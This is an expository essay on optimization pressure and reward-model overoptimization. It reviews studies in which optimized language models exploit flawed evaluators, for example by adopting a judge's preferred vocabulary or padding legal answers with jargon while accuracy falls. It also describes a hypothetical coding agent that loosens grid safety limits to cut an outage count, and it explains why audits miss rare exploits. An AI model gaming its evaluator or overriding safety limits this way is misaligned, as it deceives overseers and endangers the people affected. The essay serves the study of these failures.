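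With n = 1,024, the two measures differ slightly. On average, 1/1,025 of the reference distribution scores at least as high as the winner, which is 10 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. The KL divergence is 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits. It is lower because the best of 1,024 draws misses the top 1/1,024 of the distribution 37% of the time. An optimizer that always drew from that top slice would have a KL divergence of exactly 10 bits.

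By either measure, doubling n adds only about one bit, so reaching high pressure this way takes a very large number of samples. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went as far as n = 60,000 in experiments with language models, which is only about 10 nats, or 14 bits. Best-of-n can raise an option's probability at most n-fold, since an option has to be drawn before it can win. With n = 1,024, an exploit that makes up one in 2^20 of the reference distribution wins at most about once in 1,024 runs, so limiting n gives some protection.

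### A random audit against a blind search

Now suppose that one option in 2^20, or 1,048,576, is an exploit, and that exploits get the highest scores of all. An auditor draws 1,000 options at random and compares each one's score with its true value. The chance that the audit misses every exploit is

(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^1,000 ≈ 99.9%.

Even if the ministry's engineers checked a hundred thousand lives, they would have a 91% chance of seeing no exploit. An optimizer running best-of-n with n = 2^20 has a 63% chance (1 − 1/e) of sampling at least one exploit, in which case it selects one.

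The auditor would need a much larger sample, roughly 3 million random checks that all come out clean, to be 95% confident that exploits make up less than one in a million options. If the rate were exactly one in a million, N checks would all come out clean with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N, which falls below 5% at about N = 3 million. An optimizer that then drew a billion options could still meet almost a thousand exploits.

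Gaps of this size already exist for language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that safety evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that never appears in the tests can therefore still occur often enough in use to matter, even if both sets of queries come from the same distribution.

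An auditor can learn more from a small sample by recording more than pass or fail. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, including probabilities too small to show up in a single try. They transformed these values, fitted a line to the ten highest, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. But the method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones, so it doesn't forecast the risk from an optimizer that uses each score to decide what to try next.

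The optimizer beat the auditor in the example because it drew a thousand times as many options. An auditor who also drew 2^20 options would have had the same 63% chance of drawing an exploit. Blind search needs as many samples for one as for the other, so the optimizer's advantage must come from other differences between them. The optimizer can use the score as a guide, it needs only one flaw, and it never has to find out an option's true value.

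### Search that follows the score

Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and exactly one combination of them is an exploit. There are 2^20 combinations, so a blind search needs about a million draws on average. If the score rises a little with every choice that matches the exploit, however, the optimizer can start from any plan, change one choice at a time and keep the changes that raise the score. It finds the exploit after scoring 21 plans.

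With 400 choices there are about 10^120 combinations, far too many for a blind search, but the guided search needs only 401 scores. *Optimization* makes a similar point about evolution. Shaking atoms in a box would never produce a rabbit, but natural selection can, because it keeps small improvements and builds on them. Guidance works only if the score rises with partial progress. If the score in the 20-choice example rose only once every choice was right, the optimizer would again need about a million tries.

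Neural networks can provide very good hints. An optimizer with access to the network can calculate the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each feature of an option changed slightly, and then adjust all the features at once. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of search on an artificial problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network to tell whether a point in 500-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then found errors by starting from individual points and following the gradient for up to 1,000 steps while staying on the same sphere.

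On the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In so many dimensions, a region can be too small to hit by chance and still lie close to almost every point.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network on a million points and estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, which corresponds to 66 bits. Someone testing a billion random points a second would wait about 3,000 years, on average, for a single error. But this network's boundary is a 500-dimensional ellipsoid, and simple algebra showed that 325 of its 500 axes had the wrong length. A search that used this fact could go straight to an error by moving along one of those axes.

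When the simpler network was trained on 50 million points, it got every axis right and had no errors, so guidance could not help an optimizer find one. The gradient search also found no errors in the original network in spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions, though there may have been some.

Auditors can use guided search too. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for failures in simulated cars and in a simulated humanoid that was supposed to stay standing. The typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 random trials, after only 300,000 training trials. The researchers trained another network to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall. The finished humanoid fell too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used examples from earlier versions, which fell more often. When they tested the positions that the network rated most dangerous, they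 found a fall after about 33 trials. In the median case, this method needed 3,100 times fewer trials than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for the cars.

The method worked partly because the finished agents failed in ways related to how earlier agents had failed. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it would not be enough if the two sets of failures looked nothing alike. It also helped that anyone can recognize a fall or a crash.

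### One flaw against all of them

Even a blind search favors the optimizer once there are several flaws. Suppose the classifier has 100 separate flaws and each accounts for one option in 2^20. The optimizer can use any of them, so it finds its first exploit after about 10,500 draws on average. An auditor who wants to find every flaw needs about 5.4 million draws, more than 500 times as many, and spends most of them finding the last few.

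Uesato and colleagues prove that if a searcher knows how likely an agent is to fail in each situation, the fastest way to find a failure is to try the most dangerous situation over and over. An attacker could do this, but an auditor who did would learn nothing about the other situations. If the flaws share a cause, though, one discovery can expose many of them to the auditor.

### The cost of true values

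The optimizer needs only scores, which are usually quick to compute. If the ministry's classifier scores a thousand lives a second, it can score 2^20 lives in under 18 minutes. The auditor also has to find out how good each life really is. If a panel takes half an hour per life, 3 million checks take 1.5 million hours of reading.

Physical tests can require even more resources. Uesato and colleagues consider a company for which one accident caused by its self-driving car would outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would need at least 100 million miles of random testing, with a person behind the wheel, to be reasonably confident that the car meets this standard.

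An auditor can avoid most of this work by copying the optimizer. In the example with one exploit in 2^20, the auditor could run the same best-of-n search and ask the panel to judge only the winner. If the search found an exploit, that one judgement would expose it, provided the panel had more information than the records contain. But a clean result is only weak evidence about what a longer search, or one that follows the gradient, would find.

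### Objections to measuring pressure in bits

A number of bits means little unless the reference distribution is specified. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates Yudkowsky's measure with an explicit default distribution, and one commenter replied that choosing this distribution is "the entire problem". The ministry has at least two options. It could use the lives people actually lead, of which perhaps one in a billion involves permanent sedation, making it a 30-bit outcome. Or, if its planning software drafts proposals from a list of drugs and routines, it could use those drafts, where sedation might appear one time in a thousand, or 10 bits. The first figure indicates how unlikely the classifier's training records were to include such a life, and the second indicates how soon a search through the drafts would find one. An auditor who knew only the 30-bit figure would badly underestimate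 the risk of the search finding sedation.

Another complaint is that the measure ignores the time and computation a search uses. A commenter on *Optimization* observed that if nobody counts these, the best algorithm is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky had suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, and he calls efficient optimization "intelligence". The discussion under Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) also contains a partial defense of the measure. If a system has fixed hardware and a deadline, an inefficient search achieves nothing in time, so it gets a low figure anyway.

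The number of bits still doesn't determine whether a problem is hard. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared subtraction with finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. A random guess can have the same chance of solving either problem, so both can have the same number of bits. But any pocket calculator can subtract, while nobody knows an efficient method that works for all such formulas. For the same reason, an exploit's rarity doesn't determine how long a guided search would take to find it.

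Armstrong was more concerned that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. A solution could take ten thousand more bits than the best human one and be only slightly better. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that includes the size of the improvement, but the candidates either change with the units of value or depend heavily on the worst outcome included. An evaluator can face two exploits that are equally rare, and so equal in bits, but differ enormously in the harm they do.

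The same amount of optimization pressure can also do different amounts of damage depending on the method. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence, both to improve results and to spoil them. With best-of-n, the divergence grows roughly as the logarithm of n. With reinforcement learning, it grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare methods, because some changes increase it without affecting the score or the true value. For example, if the ministry's software started writing all its plans in French, it would move far from the reference distribution without getting better at fooling the classifier.

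A small, well-aimed change can raise a model's score without improving its performance on the actual task. Wahi reports that a revised prompt made a language model adopt an automated judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of its explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model got no better at its actual task of identifying defects. Wahi therefore uses distance from the reference distribution only to set a conditional upper limit on how much score and true value can differ, and argues that this distance cannot be used to rank methods by how vulnerable they are.

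KL divergence measures optimization pressure more reliably when the method stays the same. Gao and colleagues obtained regular curves for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning separately, but the two methods looked much more alike at equal values of the score being optimized than at equal KL divergence.

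## How true value changes as pressure rises

When an optimizer searches harder, the winning score goes up on average. The winning option's true value can rise or fall, depending on the kind of errors the evaluator makes. Small errors spread over all the options reduce the benefit of searching, but a large error on one rare option can make a long search worse than no search.

### Ordinary noise and a rare flaw

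Suppose the ministry's planning software drafts n plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score. We measure true value in standard deviations, with 0 for an average life, so a life worth 1 is better than about 84% of lives. Each plan's score is its true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

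Since true value and error vary equally, error makes up half of a high score on average. Let m be the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winning score then averages √2 × m, and the winner's true value averages half of that, or m/√2. For n = 1,000, m is 3.24, so on average the winner's score is about 4.6 and its true value is about 2.3.

Now suppose that one plan in 10,000 has a true value of −5 and outscores every other plan. The software picks such a plan whenever it drafts one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ when it drafts n plans. For n = 1,000, the probability is 9.5%, and the expected true value is 0.905 × 2.29 − 0.095 × 5, or about 1.6.

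| Plans drafted (n) | KL divergence | Winning score, noise only | True value, noise only | Chance of drafting a flawed plan | True value with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.2 bits | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 4.6 | 2.3 | 9.5% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 11.8 bits | 5.4 | 2.7 | 63% | −2.2 |

With noise alone, more drafts always help, though each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. With the flaw, true value peaks at about 1.8 at around 300 drafts and then falls. Beyond about 4,000 drafts, people would be better off on average if the ministry picked a plan at random. Researchers use the word *overoptimization* for the range where the score keeps rising while true value falls.

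No single run produces a value close to the average of −2.2. At n = 10,000, the ministry gets a plan worth about 2.7 in 37% of runs and one worth −5 in the rest. With only 100 drafts, it would have had a 99% chance of never encountering the flaw.

Making the flaw rarer delays the decline in true value but doesn't prevent it. If one plan in 100,000 is flawed, true value peaks at about 2.3 when n is near 2,500, then declines as before. An ordinary accuracy check would barely reveal either flaw. If one plan in 10,000 is flawed and the flawed plans score 10, the correlation between score and true value over random plans is 0.70, compared with 0.71 without them.

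### The optimizer's curse

Even when noise does no harm, it causes disappointment. In the example with 1,000 drafts and no flaw, the ministry expects a life worth 4.6 and gets one worth 2.3. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the same happens to anyone who takes the highest estimate at face value, even if the estimates, like the bids in Arbital's auction, are each right on average.

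In the simplest example in "The Optimizer's Curse", three options are all worth 0, and the estimates of their values have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so choosing that option leads to an average disappointment of 0.85. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options and to about 2 with thirty.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate a and the truly best option b. Then

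estimate(a) − value(a) ≥ estimate(a) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the second holds because a has the highest estimate. The estimates are right on average, so the last difference averages zero and the disappointment with a averages at least zero. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

The size of the disappointment depends on how the errors are related. If the classifier overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking doesn't favor lucky plans, so only errors that differ between plans produce the curse. The disappointment also shrinks when the options differ more in true value, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, they originally reported a disappointment of 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after a reader found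 an error in the simulation.

Their remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and use Bayes' rule to combine it with a prior, the distribution of values expected before seeing the estimate. This pulls high estimates down. In the ministry's noise-only example, the adjustment halves every score, so the forecast for the best of 1,000 drafts drops from 4.6 to the correct value of 2.3.

Halving every score leaves the order of the plans unchanged, so the ministry still picks the same plan. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the remedy, made this point and suggested that the remedy is mainly useful for budgeting for a worse result. But shrinking estimates can change the choice when some are noisier than others. In Arbital's example, options worth −$20 usually beat options worth $10 because their estimates had a standard deviation of $100 instead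 of $2. If we expect values to be around $0 with a standard deviation of $20, an estimate of $150 for a noisy option shrinks to less than $6, while an estimate of $10 for one of the others shrinks only to $9.90, so the bad options almost never win.

Shrinking the scores does not stop rare flawed plans from winning. If flawed plans score 10, halving every score gives them 5, and they still come first. The ministry could reject them if it knew roughly how common they are and how they score, because it could then include the flaw in its prior. One plan in 10,000 is flawed, while noise alone would give a score of 10 or more to fewer than one in a trillion, so Bayes' rule would correctly put the expected value of a plan that scores 10 at almost −5. Ben-Haim asks more generally where the probabilities for this remedy are supposed to come from.

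### The measured curves

Drawing such a curve for a real language model would require people to judge an enormous number of answers. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model, a network that scores answers. It had 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better, and trained smaller reward models on 90% of these comparisons. These models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and their score is called the *proxy reward*.

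They then optimized the proxy reward and checked the results against the gold reward, which rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the gold reward followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to each experiment. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. It then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve drawn through points already known. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

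The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. So if the formulas hold that far, a developer who overshoots the peak by a small factor still keeps part of the gain.

The ministry's example helps to explain α and β. With noise alone, true value is almost proportional to d, from 0.92d for 10 drafts to 0.95d for 10,000, so noise can make α smaller but does not produce a β. Garrabrant's observation about normal distributions implies that such noise cannot make the gold reward fall, and Gao and colleagues also prove this. The fall must therefore have another cause, which they expect to be mainly extremal failure, though their experiments didn't isolate it. Occasional enormous errors could also break the proof's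 assumptions.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winning answer was a sponge, with a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely. The gold reward is also flawed here, since it is higher for the pothole than for the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

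Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, while β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More preference data also made proxies more robust. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise reports that reward models with 160 million parameters did better than ones with 70 million over repeated rounds of training.

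Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy sooner. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The larger model gained less because it started from better answers, but the gap between proxy and gold was about the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model could deliberately manipulate its evaluator. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

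They also tested a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward in proportion to how far the model has moved from its starting point. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. It affected the gold reward much as stopping the training earlier did. They had some evidence that this finding depends on the training settings.

### Training without a separate reward model

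Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization occurs even in methods that have no reward model for the language model to exploit. The best known of these methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on pairs of answers. It makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the original model.

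Researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each method they tried seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 then judged how often the summaries beat the ones in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, this win rate rose and then fell. Models with more freedom to move did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and got worse with further training.

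Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. But a parabola in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the experiment supports the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula.

The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers, whereas DPO always rewards a wider one. The IPO result shows that a decline isn't inevitable over the range tested, though a longer search might still have led to a decline.

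Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference data that don't fully determine what the model learns. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The training objective depends only on how A compares with B. A model that gives A and B half the probability each optimizes this objective, but so does a model that puts all its probability on C. In DPO, the language model's own probabilities serve as the evaluator, which can lack coverage just as a separate evaluator can.

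In DPO and SLiC, how accurately the model's probabilities ranked pairs of answers had little or no correlation with how good its summaries were.

### Experiments from 2026

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. In the fitted law, performance again grows like the square root of the KL divergence, up to a limit that depends on the amount of preference data.

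*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. In a medical test outside the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a science test, the gold score fell from 67.5% to an average of 50.4%. Written criteria therefore did not prevent overoptimization, and the gold score fell much more in science than in medicine.

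The decline comes much sooner in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger test of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

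The KL divergence recorded at step 45, about 0.007, is probably an average per token (a word or part of a word), as training software often reports. Over an answer of 300 tokens, it would add up to about 2 nats, so the small figure probably isn't evidence that even a tiny departure from the original model is dangerous. If the figure covered whole answers, in nats, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers could differ from the original model's by at most about six percentage points. Developers who limit the KL divergence need to know whether their limit applies to each token or to the whole answer.

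Another study uses ratings from people as the gold standard. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, prove that under gentle optimization the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

A√KL + B × KL.

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, but Choi and colleagues derived it from the statistics of scores and ratings. A is √2 times the correlation between scores and ratings times the standard deviation of the ratings. B depends on whether the items with extreme scores are unusually good or bad, so two evaluators with the same correlation can produce different curves. In the ministry's noise-only example, A is 1 and B is 0.

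Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the rated items in collections of summaries, translations and stories, and predicted the gain on the rest. Using both numbers gave better predictions than using A alone. When they trained a model with DPO and scored it with a reward model, the gain was about half what their idealized calculation implied.

They checked their predictions only up to 0.1 nats, which is less pressure than choosing the better of two answers (0.19 nats). They stress that a negative B means only that the gains are starting to level off, not that a fall will follow. At 0.1 nats, the formula's prediction for the ministry's flawed classifier would be only about 2% lower than its prediction for the classifier with noise alone, and that assumes the ministry knows A and B exactly. If it estimated them from 300 rated plans, there is a 97% chance that none of those plans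 would be flawed, in which case the estimates would show no sign of the flaw.

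## How much an evaluator must know to keep up

Searching through more drafts takes the ministry only a little computer time. Whether the extra drafts make people's lives better depends on how much the classifier has learned about which lives are good. Two theorems from 2026 quantify this dependence. One gives an upper limit on the true value that an optimizer can gain from a given number of human judgements. The other gives the least information an objective must contain before a very capable optimizer can safely maximize it. Both assume that nothing can be learned about the value of one option from the value of another. This assumption is false for most evaluators, so it matters how much of each result holds without it.

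### The pressure that a set of comparisons can support

The law that Aouad and colleagues fitted to their experiments has a ceiling that depends on the amount of preference data. They derive the ceiling from a simple model in which each option's true value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. People compare M pairs of options and pick the better one in each pair. A case then arises in which each option is available with probability p. For the ministry, a case is one person, and p is the share of lives open to that person.

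The optimizer chooses among the available options and may use the comparisons in any way it likes. It can move at most K nats from a reference distribution that ignores value, under which its choice would be worth μ on average. Its gain over μ is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where the logarithm is natural. The part with K comes from the following argument:

1. Under the reference distribution, the value of the chosen option is just a draw from the normal distribution.
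2. If optimization moves a distribution by K nats, the new average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f.
3. Let f be t times the option's value above μ, for some positive number t. For a normal distribution, the logarithm in step 2 is then at most t²σ²/2, so t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
4. Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the right side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

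The part with M is simpler to explain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different options. Because values are independent, the comparisons give no information about the other options, each of which is still worth μ on average. The optimizer can do no better than take the best available option among those compared, and on average at most 2pM of these are available. The highest of N normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a similar calculation for a random number of options replaces log N with log(1 + 2pM). Mistakes in the comparisons do not raise this limit.

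Once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), more pressure no longer raises the ceiling. For one more bit of pressure to be useful, the ministry has to double 1 + 2pM, which takes about twice as many comparisons. Doubling the number of drafts in a best-of-n search also adds about one bit, so the number of comparisons has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of drafts, even though each comparison costs far more than a draft.

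To show that an optimizer can get close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues pick √(2M) options in advance and compare every pair. This ranks them well even when people make some mistakes, but ranking twice as many options takes four times as many comparisons. For large M and K, the method's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The table shows the gain and the ceiling when every option is available (p = 1).

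| Comparisons | Highest pressure that could be useful | Ceiling on the gain | Pressure that full ranking supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 bits | 3.9σ | 5.5 bits |
| 1 million | 20.9 bits | 5.4σ | 10.5 bits |
| 1 billion | 30.9 bits | 6.5σ | 15.4 bits |

A million times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only about two thirds. The figures are lower when comparisons made for one case are rarely useful in another. If each life is open to only one person in a thousand, 1,000 comparisons support at most 1.6 bits of pressure instead of 11.

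### Testing the law on language models

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of questions people had asked chatbots and had a language model write 600 answers to each. Pairing these answers gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons.

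For the test, they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They ran best-of-n against each proxy with n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. If the theory is right, this peak should rise linearly with √log M.

For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak across ten training sizes. The square root of M explained 80.3% and M itself 57.1%, so the experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to either. But log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test found no difference between it and √log M. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M (95.4% against 95.1%).

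The two forms are hard to separate because they have almost the same shape over this range. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, log M goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and its correlation with its own square root is about 0.999. With accurate labels, the square root fitted significantly better than log M for the larger proxies (the 1.7-billion and 4-billion models), but the differences were small. For the 4-billion model, the figures were 97.0% for the square root and 96.3% for log M when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

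The choice between the two forms has a modest effect on forecasts. Under the √log M law, collecting 300 million comparisons, a thousand times the largest set in the experiment, would raise the peak by about 0.85 times as much as it rose over the whole experiment. Under the log M law, it would raise the peak by about 1.1 times as much. In both cases, each further improvement requires multiplying the amount of data. The experiment is much stronger evidence for this slow growth than for the exact formula or the mechanism in the proof.

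### How many bits a safe objective must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about a designer's true values an objective must contain for maximizing it to be safe. In their model, the designer fixes the objective, and then the agent learns everything about its environment and chooses whatever maximizes that objective. The objective can be a formula, a written constitution or a network trained on comparisons, because the theorem depends only on how many bits of information the objective contains about the designer's true values. Nobody could construct the objective from a message with fewer bits.

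Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two others. The first knows nothing about the environment or the designer's values, and the best it can achieve is the *contemporary value*. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. The second knows the environment perfectly but maximizes an objective that contains no information about the designer's values, and it achieves the *primordial value*. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximizes the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They therefore expect the primordial value to be far below the contemporary value, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two.

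Let T be the safety threshold and B the baseline, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Let a be the *attainability*: for each outcome, take the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and let a be the highest of these chances. An agent that stays at or above the threshold on average needs an objective with at least

D(T‖B) / a bits,

where D(T‖B) = T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B)). This is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability B.

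Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy case. Every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe and each is attainable with probability one in a million. The designer wants the agent to reach a safe outcome at least half the time.

1. Deal an endless list of outcomes at random into a million piles, then choose one pile at random. Only the outcomes in that pile are attainable, so each outcome has the required one-in-a-million chance.
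2. The designer has to write the objective without knowing which pile it will be. The agent finds out, and takes the outcome with the highest score in that pile.
3. The top-scoring outcomes of the million piles must therefore be safe at least half the time on average. With an uninformative objective, they would be safe 1% of the time.
4. Raising this chance from 1% to 50% takes at least D(0.5‖0.01) ≈ 2.33 bits of information about the outcomes in a pile.
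5. Information about one pile is useless for the others, because values are independent. The requirements add up to about 2.3 million bits. Learning more about some piles and less about others does not lower the total.

If each comparison provides at most one bit, the designer needs at least 2.3 million of them. The ministry has a hundred thousand ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, each containing at most 6.7 bits, for a total of at most about 670,000 bits. The same inequality then implies that the agent would reach a safe outcome at most 21% of the time.

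The number of bits the designer needs grows slowly as the desired chance of safety rises. A 99% chance would take 6.5 million bits, less than three times as many as a 50% chance. The number also grows slowly as safe outcomes become rarer. If only one outcome in a million were safe, a 50% chance of safety would take about 9 million bits. But the number grows in direct proportion to 1/a, so if each outcome were attainable with a probability of one in a billion, the designer would need 2.3 billion bits.

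Most of these bits are needed because the designer must finish the objective before knowing which pile is attainable. If the designer could find out first, the bound would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.33 bits. Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent could keep updating its objective by asking about outcomes it is unsure of or getting feedback on its actions. Their theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, so it doesn't count against Hibbard's proposal of an evaluator that keeps learning.

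A requirement of 2.3 million bits is not necessarily out of reach either. That is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a short novel in plain text. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real number is prohibitive, using the example of a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software. If its objective counts outages, the agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which would reduce the count but risk a catastrophic blackout. The researchers suggest that specifying one outcome, a complete history of requests, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

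Terabytes are probably the wrong number to multiply by, because picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it completely. In the paper's own analysis, the KL factor depends on the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 20 bits, however long its full description is. The KL factor would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare among those the agent could bring about. The case for a prohibitive number therefore rests mainly on attainability.

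### Why extra pressure stalls in one model and is disastrous in the other

In Aouad and colleagues' model, the ceiling stops rising when the pressure exceeds what the data can support, while in Marklund and colleagues' model, an agent with too little information causes a catastrophe. But in both models, an uninformed optimizer ends up with an option typical of those it could have chosen.

Suppose that in Aouad and colleagues' model, the evaluator gives an extremely high score to a life that nobody has compared with anything. The optimizer chooses it, and its true value averages μ. The reference distribution also averages μ, so on average the optimizer neither gains nor loses. The ceiling is even more favorable because it assumes an optimizer that makes the best possible use of the comparisons. Such an optimizer can ignore pressure it doesn't need and keep choosing the best life it knows about.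 A real optimizer that follows a flawed score may do worse than the ceiling, as in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the gold reward fell.

Marklund and colleagues assume a starting state that is much better than a typical attainable outcome. In the toy case, this could mean that 90% of random actions lead to a safe outcome, because most change little, while only 1% of attainable outcomes are safe. An agent that maximizes an uninformative objective gets a typical attainable outcome, so the average chance of safety falls from 90% to 1%. This is why they can also prove that a suitably limited optimizer improves on the starting state even with very little information, although an unlimited one would be catastrophic.

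So the two results differ more in their starting points than in how they treat optimization. The normal distribution in Aouad and colleagues' model is reasonable for a language model that chooses among its own ordinary answers, since those answers are the starting point. For the ministry, the starting point depends on what its software can propose. If the software only rearranges ordinary lives, a useless score leads to an ordinary life. But if it can propose any combination of drugs and surroundings, most possible lives may be far worse than the ones people lead now, which would make a useless score dangerous.

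### When one option's value reveals another's

The independence assumption makes learning look harder than it is. Under it, a panel that condemns one sedated life provides no information about another in which the person sleeps ten minutes longer. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues shows that real evaluators do better. All the test prompts were new, so none of the answers that the proxies scored had appeared in a comparison. If the value of each answer had been independent of the others, the proxies could not have gained anything. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, but the proof doesn't explain how a network does this.

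Independence also rules out some of the worst exploits. If an unseen option's value is unrelated to everything the evaluator learned, the evaluator's errors can't systematically favor harmful options. It might overrate an unseen life, but that life would be no worse than average. By contrast, the classifier overrates Life D because it generalizes from contented people who gave the same survey answers. Similarity between options can therefore greatly reduce the data an evaluator needs, but it can also expose the evaluator to exploits.

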